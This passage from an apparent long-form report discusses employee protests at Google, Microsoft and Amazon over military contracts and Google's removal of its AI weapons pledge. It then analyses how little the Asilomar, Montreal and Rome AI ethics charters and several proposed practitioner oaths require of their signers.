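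Microsoft employees made two such attempts. In October 2018, some of them published an anonymous letter asking the company not to bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract, after a Pentagon official said the programme was about increasing the department's "lethality", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract a year later, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon.

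The second letter, in February 2019, concerned a $479 million contract to adapt Microsoft's HoloLens headset for US soldiers. The adapted headset would give them thermal imaging and night vision, and the Army's stated aim was "increased lethality". The signers demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an independent ethics board with power to enforce the policy. Their letter began, "we refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression". Like the employees at Amazon, they did not say what refusing would involve. An organiser told Gizmodo on the first day that over 50 people had signed, at a company of about 130,000. The count later passed 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*.

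SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft defends Pentagon HoloLens contract after employee pushback* (2019) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contract within days. He said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms.

The headset failed for other reasons. Soldiers who tested it complained of headaches and nausea. In April 2025 the Army let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and it does not intend to field any version of the device, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The Army has since paid Anduril and a start-up to develop a successor.

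### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. CNBC (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that four months before signing, Google officials worried that customers could use its services for "the facilitation of human rights violations", or that the public would link the company to such violations. In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon called on their companies to withdraw from the contract and cut ties with the Israeli military. They signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them later worked on the contract.

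An official at the Israeli finance ministry said in 2021 that the Nimbus contract did not allow the companies to shut down services under boycott pressure or deny them to particular parts of the government. Leaving Nimbus early would probably have breached the contract, whereas Google could let Maven lapse after eighteen months without breaking any agreement.

Protests grew after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began its war in Gaza. Google said that Nimbus was not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work, but internal documents reported by The Washington Post later showed that Google had given the Israeli military greater access to its AI tools after the attack. On 16 April 2024 employees from the group No Tech for Apartheid occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for several hours, and police arrested nine of them. Google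 fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. The protesters counted more than 50 firings in total, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Google said that everyone it fired had been personally involved in disruption, while the organisers said that some had only stood nearby. Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "debate politics".

A month later, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly five per cent of its staff, signed an internal letter asking Google to investigate whether armies were using its technology, end any military access to DeepMind's models and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They argued that military work conflicted with Google's own AI principles. They kept their jobs but reportedly received no meaningful answer.

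At Microsoft, Hossam Nasr worked on the cloud service Azure and helped start a group called No Azure for Apartheid. He says he had not known that his work was helping the Israeli military. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that in October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. By the organisers' count, well over a thousand people signed the group's petition, which demanded that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military and disclose its ties.

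In April 2025, an engineer named Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, at the company's fiftieth anniversary event and accused him of profiting from war. Suleyman had signed the 2018 pledge as a founder of DeepMind. Microsoft fired Aboussad and made a second protester, Vaniya Agrawal, leave before her notice period ended. It also fired an engineer who shouted at Nadella during a conference in May. In August, it fired four more employees after an encampment on campus and a sit-in at the office of the company's president, Brad Smith.

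This campaign did get a result. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft ordered a second review. In September Smith told staff that the company had disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He credited the newspaper's reporting, not the protesters. Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military continued, and the dismissed employees did not get their jobs back.

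American labour law may not protect such protesters. The National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", which usually means over pay and working conditions. It less clearly covers campaigns about what the company sells and to whom. Workers who occupy the premises have a weaker case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer could fire workers who had seized its factory. The workers Google fired in 2024 complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, but the board does not seem to have published a ruling on whether the firings were lawful. For most of 2025 it had too few members to decide any cases.

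In 2019 Google fired several employees who had been active in protests, including some against selling cloud services to the US border agency. The company said they had broken its data security rules. The labour board's lawyers brought charges over some of the dismissals, but the dispute reportedly ended in a private settlement in 2022, so it set no precedent.

### Should engineers refuse defence work?

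Smith had set out the case for selling to the armed forces in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He argued that American soldiers answer to civilians in the presidency, Congress and the courts. Because soldiers risk their lives for everyone in the country, including the people who write its software, he said they deserve its best technology. He accepted that AI weapons raise serious questions, but thought governments would answer them badly if the people who understood the technology withdrew "from the conversation". Employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another one.

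Others go further than Smith. They argue that if a few thousand engineers at one company can deny the army a tool, those engineers have a veto over national defence that no voter gave them. In their view, the veto weakens only democracies, because authoritarian rivals do not let their engineers refuse. They also argue that better software may save lives. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Finally, they argue that another firm will take the contract, perhaps one with fewer scruples.

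The employees answer the democratic argument by saying that a government's right to buy weapons does not give it a right to any particular person's labour. Elected officials decide what the army needs, then look for someone willing to supply it. A doctor may refuse to take part in a lawful execution without overruling the legislature. Many of the engineers were also not American, and people all over the world used their products. Nadella's principle is hard to apply consistently, because Israel's government is elected too, and Microsoft withheld technology from part of it in 2025. If the reports of mass surveillance were accurate, most people would probably say that Microsoft was right. That would mean a supplier may sometimes refuse an elected government, and the disagreement is over which cases justify refusal.

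The claim that others will take the contract also weakens the claim about a veto. If Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon were ready to do the work, Google's staff could only have delayed the army briefly. Defenders of military work can reply that even a delay does harm, citing the Kabul strike of August 2021. That example is not very convincing, because the strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and the Pentagon had kept using its algorithms. Maven's early detections had been wrong more than half the time. Nobody can say whether a better version would have existed by the time of the strike, or whether the people who ordered it would have used that version. A Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

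The claim was correct as a prediction, though, since Maven went ahead and became far larger than the contract Google dropped. The signers of the 2018 letter had anticipated the point, and wrote that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". This is a good reason for people who think the work is wrong to stay out of it, but not a reason to expect that the work will stop.

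Microsoft's actions in 2025 lend some support to Smith's argument for staying involved. The company could switch off the Israeli unit's services only because it was the supplier. However, its first review had missed the problem, and it acted after journalists reported what its customer was doing. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has less influence than Smith suggested.

The employees' best objection was to his offer to let them transfer. Engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help architects design buildings and surgeons learn to operate. They could not ask to leave a weapons project without knowing they were on one, and by the time they found out, the Army already had their work. Nasr's experience with Azure five years later was similar. General-purpose AI models make the problem worse because nearly everyone at the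 company contributes to the same model, so there may be no other team to move to.

### Why the petitions stopped working

In 2018 Google had strong reasons to give in. It was competing with other companies for a small number of AI specialists, who could find a new job within days, and the petitioners reminded Pichai of this. Maven was still a small contract, though executives hoped it would become a large one. Staff could also organise easily, because Google had long encouraged them to criticise its products on internal mailing lists and forums.

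Most of this had changed by the time of the Nimbus sit-ins. Technology companies had laid off large numbers of employees since 2022, so staff were more afraid to threaten resignation and managers were less worried when they did. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company learned from the episode, closed many of its mailing lists and shut down its internal social network. She was speaking after Google had gone ahead with a new Pentagon contract despite another staff petition. In September 2024 Google also restricted discussion of wars and international relations on Memegen, its forum for jokes and complaints. Laura Nolan thinks companies now hope AI will replace some of their engineers, and an anonymous DeepMind researcher in the same article agreed that automation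 had made it harder to push back.

Military customers had also become more valuable. According to In These Times, the five largest contracts that US military and intelligence agencies gave to big technology companies between 2019 and 2022 totalled more than $62 billion. Google had been unusual among leading AI developers in restricting such work, and by the end of 2024 even newer developers were doing it. OpenAI had a partnership with Anduril, and Anthropic was supplying its models to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. An engineer who left Google on principle therefore had fewer employers to choose from that did no military work.

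The protesters' numbers had fallen too. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, while about 400 across Google and Amazon signed the 2021 letter against Nimbus. One reason may be that the Maven letter united people who opposed all military work with people who only thought it was bad for Google's reputation. Nimbus, by contrast, involved a conflict that bitterly divided the staff.

### Google removes its prohibitions

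On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of four AI applications that it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in *Responsible AI*, a Google post about the company's latest annual report. They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had since published frameworks for using it safely, and that countries were now competing for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

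Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It did not mention weapons or tell readers that it had removed anything. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck found the change by comparing the new page with an archived copy from a few days earlier. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions.

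Google's reasons explain why it wanted more national security work better than why it had to drop this list. The old principles already allowed many kinds of military work, and a company can support a democracy's defence and still decline to make weapons. New AI safety frameworks do not obviously replace a promise about weapons either, since few cover military use. The point about general-purpose technology is more persuasive. A rule about a product's "principal purpose" made some sense for an image-recognition tool built for one customer, but a large language model has no principal purpose, so Google could have sold one to an army for almost any task without breaking the old rule.

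Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, thought it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality". Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who had helped write the academics' letter against Maven, said the change was a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) presented the change as a reason to replace voluntary rules with binding law.

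Irani's judgment is a little harsh, because the promise did affect some decisions while it lasted, perhaps including the JEDI bid. It also gave employees something to quote when they objected to contracts. The DeepMind staff who wrote to management in May 2024 could argue that the company was breaking its own rules. That argument was much weaker nine months later, after Google had dropped the promise.

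Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase prohibited anyone from ever using DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. He also signed the narrower 2018 pledge, which Google never controlled, and Google's deletion of its list did not release him from that pledge.

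## Ethics charters open to signature, 2017 to 2026

Three well-known AI ethics charters are still open to signature: the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI (2018) and the Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020). Google could delete its list because it had written the list itself, but a company that signs someone else's charter cannot rewrite it, which ought to make the commitment harder to escape. The three charters cover far more than the texts on weapons do, from privacy and schooling to energy use, but they require very little of their signers.

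### Who wrote them

The Asilomar Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in California from 5 to 8 January 2017, eighteen months before it launched the 2018 pledge. More than 100 researchers and other experts attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of the attendees supported it, and 23 principles passed. That threshold meant the Institute could fairly present the list as a consensus, but it was also likely to exclude any principle that a tenth of the attendees disliked.

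Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* recounts that the Université de Montréal began a public consultation in November 2017 with a draft built around seven values, and over the next year held about 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. A mostly academic team then wrote the final text, which has ten principles divided into about 60 clauses. The team included Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, a participant's account, describes the signing on 4 December 2018 in front of about 500 people and says the principles were meant to form the basis of new rules and laws.

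The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope, drafted the Rome Call. The first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry. Microsoft and IBM signed "in a show of support", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020).

### Who has signed

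Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Their page shows 5,720 signatures, slightly more than the 2018 pledge has. The wiki divides the same total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The signatories include Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

Citizens and organisations can both sign the Montreal Declaration. Innovating Canada put the number of individual signers at more than 2,200, and the Université de Montréal's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 306 organisations, including the city of Montreal, McGill University and Quebec's financial regulator. The university does not seem to screen signers very strictly, since the list also includes the Munich embassy of Užupis, an artists' district of Vilnius that declared itself a republic in the 1990s. An earlier version, with 277 entries, listed "Prologue.AI"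 and "Prologue AI" separately.

The Rome Call has attracted the largest companies and the most senior religious leaders. Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to promote it. Eight universities signed in October 2022, and Jewish and Muslim representatives signed at the Vatican alongside the Academy's president in January 2023, according to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge* reports that Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed in April 2024. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, also endorsed the Call (Vatican News, 2024). In July 2024 the foundation took it to Hiroshima, where it counted eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. The participants also produced a document on generative AI, in which they asked for "sustained commitment from all stakeholders" (Holy See Press Office,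 2024). Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and Salesforce in October 2025.

### What a signer has to do

Most clauses of the Montreal Declaration and the Rome Call contain the word "must", while most of the Asilomar Principles use "should". In all three, however, the subject of the sentence is usually an AI system or its development, and seldom the signer. The clauses also vary widely in how precise they are:

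| Charter | An abstract clause | The most specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible" | A system involved in court decisions "should provide a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority" |
| Montreal | AI "must contribute to the creation of a just and equitable society" | People who use a chatbot should have no trouble telling "whether they are interacting with an AIS or a real person" (an AIS is an AI system) |
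| Rome | "the needs of all human beings must be taken into consideration" | "each person must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine" |

The abstract clauses rule out almost nothing, since hardly any company believes that its product makes society less just. Compliance with the specific clauses can be checked, because anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself, and a judge can ask to see the explanation. But the Asilomar clause applies only to the few people who build systems for courts, and complying with the chatbot clauses costs a company very little.

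The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also contains demands that would be burdensome to meet. The code of public and private algorithms "must always be accessible" to the relevant authorities and stakeholders for checking. A software company that took this literally would have to open its source code to inspection. It could probably avoid doing so, because the introduction calls the principles "general and abstract" and allows one to limit another. The company might cite the clause on data security, for example.

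A few sentences in the charters say what people should do. The Asilomar Principles say that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The Montreal Declaration says that "every person involved in AI development must exercise caution" by anticipating harm as far as possible and taking steps to avoid it. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) says that those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency". These are duties of a kind, but they apply equally to people who never signed, and a signature adds only that the signer agrees. The Rome Call's one sentence about its signers records their "desire to work together".

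Suppose the engineer with the image-recognition software and her firm want to sign the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the Rome Call. The signatories counted for Asilomar are researchers and other individuals, so she would sign that one for herself. She and the firm could each sign the Montreal Declaration. The firm could join the Rome Call as an organisation, and she could add her name to a separate list of endorsers. None of these signatures would bind her to refuse a particular project.

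None of the charters has an end date or a procedure for withdrawing a signature. The closest thing is an email address that the Future of Life Institute gives for people who think it added their signatures in error or have other concerns about them. The Montreal Declaration calls itself an "open guidance document", to be revised as the technology develops, so its text could change after someone signs it. The text of the Asilomar Principles has stayed the same. The Institute, which organised them, still collects signatures for them, including for a principle on how to develop superintelligence, although it now campaigns for a ban on developing it.

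None of the three texts names anyone to judge a breach. Only the Rome Call has an organisation that asks signers to account for their actions.

### Lethal decisions

The eighteenth Asilomar principle reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not rule out building the weapons and, unlike the 2015 open letter, does not call for a ban. A general could sign it in good conscience if he thought that his country could deploy such weapons without provoking a rival, or that a large arsenal would deter others from racing.

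The sixteenth Asilomar principle is harder to reconcile with the 2018 pledge. It states that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a commander who chooses to let a drone select its own targets has complied with it. The pledge's moral premise is that nobody may delegate the decision to kill. Musk signed both texts. He could treat the pledge as an exception to a general rule, but the Asilomar text contains no such exception.

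The Montreal Declaration is much clearer. It states that "the decision to kill must always be made by human beings" and that responsibility for this decision must not pass to an AI system. This is the firmest sentence on weapons in any of the three charters, and it applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Like the pledge, however, it leaves room for argument about what counts as a decision. An officer who sends an autonomous drone into a valley might claim to have decided on every death there. The declaration also does not forbid building the drone, because the engineer who writes its software does not decide to kill anyone.

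Two clauses later, the same principle seems to excuse her altogether. It says that if a reliable AI system causes harm when used as intended, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on those who developed or used it. The drafters were probably thinking of accidents, such as a sound medical system that misses a rare disease. The clause gives an absurd result for weapons, which are supposed to cause harm when they work as intended. The introduction asks readers to interpret the principles coherently, so the rule on killing should presumably prevail, but a company that wanted to sell the drone could still quote this clause.

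The Rome Call does not mention weapons, war or killing. Its closest passage describes AI systems as potential "tools to build and maintain international peace" and asks for robust digital security. Francis was talking about asylum claims when he told the signers in January 2023 that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's "life and future" to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023).

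The popes have since been far more explicit than the charter. Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI. It demands "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). A stricter passage, quoted by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), says it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". In October 2026 Leo urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban, but they did not. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) describes a separate Rome Declaration, which calls for disarmament in both AI and nuclear weapons.

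None of this binds Microsoft or Cisco. They signed the 2020 text, and the Academy has not asked them to endorse the encyclical. A company could therefore be the pope's partner in AI ethics while building the weapons he wants states to ban, without contradicting anything it had signed.

### The foundation's reporting duty

An organisation that joins the Rome Call takes on more than the text itself contains. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page sets out four requirements:

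- It must make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles.
- It must promote them in its own field and try to recruit partners.
- It must commit to report what it has done, "according to the principles of transparency and accountability".
- It must give the Call visibility.

The foundation also seeks organisations that have not adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles. In return, it offers them membership of a network and shows their endorsement on its website.

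The reporting duty is the closest any of the three charters comes to supervision, but the foundation does not say how often a signer must report, to whom, or whether the public may read the result. It names no reviewer, penalty, or procedure for removing a signer. Its mission report for October 2022 to October 2023 covers the university summit, the religious signing, a study of AI and migration, and the appointment of its scientific director to a United Nations advisory body, but not what Microsoft or IBM had done to apply the principles. News on the RenAIssance Foundation's site up to November 2026 similarly covers events such as Salesforce joining and the Academy signing an agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. There seems to be no public record of the foundation reviewing or removing any signer.

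### Microsoft as a signer

Microsoft was one of the first signers of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and its president, Brad Smith, has promoted the Call in person. When Smith signed in February 2020, Microsoft was already adapting its HoloLens headset for American soldiers. This work did not conflict with the Call, which does not mention weapons.

The surveillance case is closer. The sixth principle requires AI systems to "work securely and respect the privacy of users". An Israeli intelligence unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The user of Azure was the unit, so on a literal reading the clause protected the unit's privacy but not that of the Palestinians whose calls it stored.

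The Call is stronger where it says that people must never use AI technology "to exploit people in any way", especially the most vulnerable. Mass surveillance of a population under occupation could well qualify. Microsoft might have answered that storing a recording does not involve AI, or that surveillance for security is not exploitation, and nobody was responsible for settling the question. When the company disabled some of the unit's services in September 2025, Smith relied on its own terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Those terms had an advantage over the Call because they named the prohibited act and the customer had accepted them.

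IBM's conduct fits the same pattern. It left the general face recognition business in June 2020, less than four months after signing a charter that singles out facial recognition as a high-risk technology. The timing suggests a possible link, but the charter calls only for new forms of regulation to promote transparency and ethical compliance. IBM also announced its decision during the George Floyd protests, in a letter to Congress that cited the company's own principles.

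### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics objected to the Rome Call on the day it appeared. Fortune (2020) expected complaints that it was vague and impractical and lacked enforcement. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quoted the journalist Karen Hao, who had warned of "ethics-washing", in which superficial promises replace real action. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Axios that "specificity is critical" in dealing with the harms AI systems could cause. Her institute wanted companies to let outside researchers analyse their technology and to protect whistleblowers, both of which an outsider could check.

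Critics make two accusations, the first being that signers give up nothing. The Academy denies this, and according to a statement on the RenAIssance Foundation's site, the Call entails "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment" for signers ("relevant" is probably a literal rendering of an Italian word for "considerable"). The statement includes no figures or examples. Microsoft's record suggests the critics are right on this point, since it is hard to find anything the company gave up because it signed. A small firm that signed the Montreal Declaration and then redesigned its product may have given up more, but outsiders would have to rely on the firm's own account.

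The other accusation is that charters delay regulation. The Next Web reports a suspicion that companies use ethics programmes to deflect criticism and avoid government intervention. Microsoft and IBM also belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group with its own principles. Fortune noted that some critics accused the group of trying to weaken government rules.

The texts do not support this accusation. The Rome Call describes legal regulations as "absolutely indispensable" in some cases, and the Montreal team wanted its principles to lead to legislation. A company can still praise regulation in general while resisting every actual bill. The Next Web points out that Mark Zuckerberg called for more regulation of big technology companies just as European and American politicians were preparing to impose it, and suggested what form it should take. But no case seems to be on record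 of legislators holding back because companies had signed a charter, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 regardless. It seems more likely that charters gave companies something to talk about while legislation proceeded independently.

### The reply that charters supply a shared language

Defenders say that critics misunderstand the purpose of a charter, which is to give engineers, companies and legislators common terms, with binding rules to come later. The Academy describes its Call as a contribution to "a common language". The Montreal Declaration's lead author offered the declaration to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons as a framework for regulating AI, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

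California is the clearest example of legislators borrowing a charter's wording. In 2018 the legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, and another resolution, introduced in 2023 and available on LegiScan, also recites them. Such resolutions express an opinion and create no duties. When California regulated the most advanced models in 2025, legislators drew on a report that the governor had commissioned from experts. The Asilomar Principles state only that efforts to mitigate catastrophic risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". The 2025 act defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, and requires large developers to publish how they will manage it. Companies can be fined under the act, but not under the principles.

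The charters' chatbot clauses repeated an idea that was already becoming law. California passed a law against deceptive bots in September 2018, three months before the Montreal Declaration appeared and well before the Rome Call. The charters' defenders still seem to have a better case here, because the European Union's AI Act now requires most chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The charters may have made the idea more familiar, but that is hard to measure.

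The reply is stronger for policies inside organisations. Innovating Canada reports that signers of the Montreal Declaration often use its principles to build their own tools. Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, said in *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018) that a new observatory on the social effects of AI would "most certainly" be based on those principles. Ten agreed principles help a hospital ethics officer who needs to write a checklist quickly, but they would help just as much if nobody had signed the declaration.

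Leo XIV seems to hold a similar view of the charters' limits. He told a meeting organised by the same Academy that wrote the Rome Call that many ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world now lacks institutions able to put them into practice (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability mechanisms, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

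## Proposed oaths for AI practitioners, 2018 to 2026

Two years before it signed the Rome Call, Microsoft had suggested a promise that would bind engineers personally. In January 2018 the company released a book on AI and society. Brad Smith and the company's head of AI research, Harry Shum, wrote the foreword and their teams wrote the rest, according to their announcement, Smith and Shum's *The Future Computed* (2018). One suggestion in the book was that "it could make sense" to bind coders to a pledge like the one doctors take, as Simonite (2018) reported in *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*

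Smith later called openly for "a Hippocratic Oath for coders" in Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, and said that students around the world were already designing versions of it. His principle was that AI should do no harm. He presumably did not mean that coders should refuse to work for armies, since he defended military sales that October.

### Etzioni's revision of the doctors' oath

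Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, found the idea of an oath in Microsoft's book and published a full version in March 2018, based on the one that Louis Lasagna, a dean at Tufts University, had written for doctors in 1964. He wanted universities to make students recite Etzioni's oath before they graduated, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* (2018). John Frank Weaver, a lawyer who writes about AI, reprinted both oaths in *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2020).

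Etzioni kept most of Lasagna's framework. In his oath, AI practitioners swear to respect the work of earlier scientists, share their own knowledge, protect privacy, take care in matters of life and death, not "play at God", and remember their obligations to all their fellow human beings.

Lasagna's doctor acts "for the benefit of the sick", while Etzioni's practitioner acts for the benefit of humanity, which is much harder to consult. The doctor promises to avoid both overtreatment and the belief that no treatment works. The practitioner promises to avoid over-optimism and pessimism, but these are attitudes, so a colleague could hardly tell if she broke the promise. Etzioni also changed "I will prevent disease whenever I can" to "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can". This makes the practitioner vouch for how her software will behave, although doctors do not swear that their treatments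 will work.

Etzioni added a promise to consider whether the practitioner's work perpetuates historical biases or creates new inequality. He also added a promise that the practitioner's AI will seek to collaborate with people "rather than usurp the human role and supplant them", which anyone who builds software to automate a job would struggle to keep.

He also dropped two passages. In one, Lasagna's doctor promises not to be ashamed to say "I know not" and to call in colleagues when a patient needs their skills. This is an odd omission from an oath for AI, whose developers often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer. The other is the ending, which contains the only mention of consequences: the doctor hopes for respect and affection if she does not violate the oath.

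Etzioni's oath warns that "it may also be within AI's power to take a life" and asks practitioners to face this responsibility with humility, but it does not forbid weapons. The image-recognition engineer could swear the oath and then write targeting software for a drone, as long as she did so humbly and could explain why the drone was not playing God. A VentureBeat article published in the month that Google's part in Project Maven became public called for something blunter, such as "don't make AI that kills people".

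### Other drafts

A month before Etzioni borrowed Lasagna's opening, Virginia Eubanks published an "Oath of Digital Non-Harm" that begins with almost the same words. Eubanks had interviewed families about automated decision-making for her book *Automating Inequality*, and in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science* (2018) she argued that data scientists needed to hear from the people who face automation's worst effects. The same year, the scientist Aurélie Jean and the engineer Grégory Renard launched the Holberton-Turing Oath for AI professionals, named after the computing pioneers Betty Holberton and Alan Turing. That October, in *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists*, Abbas, Senges and Howard (2018) set up a forum where people could sign an oath, and asked companies and their human resources departments to support employees who wished to follow it.

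In 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry of University College London called for an oath covering mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields. Sample (2019) reported in *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic* that they would have to think deeply about possible applications and pursue only those that at least do no harm to society. This is stricter than it sounds for mathematicians, because they may have no application in mind, and a theorem about geometry can end up in both a medical scanner and a missile.

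Doctors wrote two of the later oaths. Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete who also works in its computer science department, published his oath in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021). Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, wrote a "Hinton Oath" after watching her son recite the medical oath. She published it in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (2025) and named it after Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could evolve beyond human control.

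The texts differ most in how much they rule out and in what happens to someone who breaks them:

| Oath | Who would take it | Its most specific promise | Who judges a breach, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2018 | Students, before graduation | To consider whether her work perpetuates historical biases | Nobody named |
| The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, by 2019 | Its AI students | To "disobey unjust requests" | Nobody named |
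| Weaver, 2020 | New employees who work with AI | To be able to explain how her work "produces any particular output" | The employer, if the oath is in the staff handbook |
| Siafakas, 2021 | Students and scientists in AI, robotics and computing | Never to use AI to develop lethal weapons | Regulators; loss of the right to work in AI |
| Suskind, 2025 | AI engineers | Not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" | Nobody named |

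None of the five oaths has an end date or a way to withdraw, which is normal, since people usually take an oath once and keep it for a career. But an engineer who swore Siafakas's oath at 22 and decided at 40 that her country needed autonomous air defences could honourably abandon it only by announcing that she had changed her mind.

Siafakas's clause on weapons is the clearest of the five and broader than the 2018 pledge. It covers "autonomous, nuclear, biological, chemical, or other lethal weapons", so it applies even when a person approves each shot. Of the four people behind the drone discussed earlier, the contractor who retrained the detector to find soldiers would plainly break it, but the academic who published the detector would not, because she did not use AI to develop a weapon.

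The rest of his oath is less careful. Practitioners promise to prevent corrupt practices "even if my life is in danger", which no medical board would demand of a doctor. They also promise to use AI to improve space travel, a promise that someone who worked only on hospital timetables would break. The printed text also forbids "hiking", evidently a misprint for "hacking".

Suskind's promises would restrict companies the most. A developer who lets anyone download a model cannot recall the copies, so a strict reading of "reversed" would forbid releasing powerful models for download. Her ban on false personas might rule out many companion chatbots. She does not mention weapons, but a drone that nobody can recall after launch would violate the promise about control. A supervised gun turret might not, although the deaths it caused could not be reversed.

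Weaver drafted his ten promises after finding fault with the earlier texts. He thought some of the wording in Etzioni's oath, which followed a medical model, suited doctors better than programmers. The Academy.ai's contract has students promise to benefit humanity "at all costs", which he found more altruistic than was realistic or perhaps even desirable. His own version has developers promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways". Nobody who trains a large neural network can honestly promise that today, so those developers would have to stop work if they took the oath seriously.

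The Academy.ai makes such a promise a condition of study. Its students sign the text, so it is closer to a contract than to a sworn oath. Its clause "disobey unjust requests" is the only one in the table that directly addresses what to do when an employer asks for something wrong. The text includes no guidance on which requests are unjust and no protection for a graduate who refuses one.

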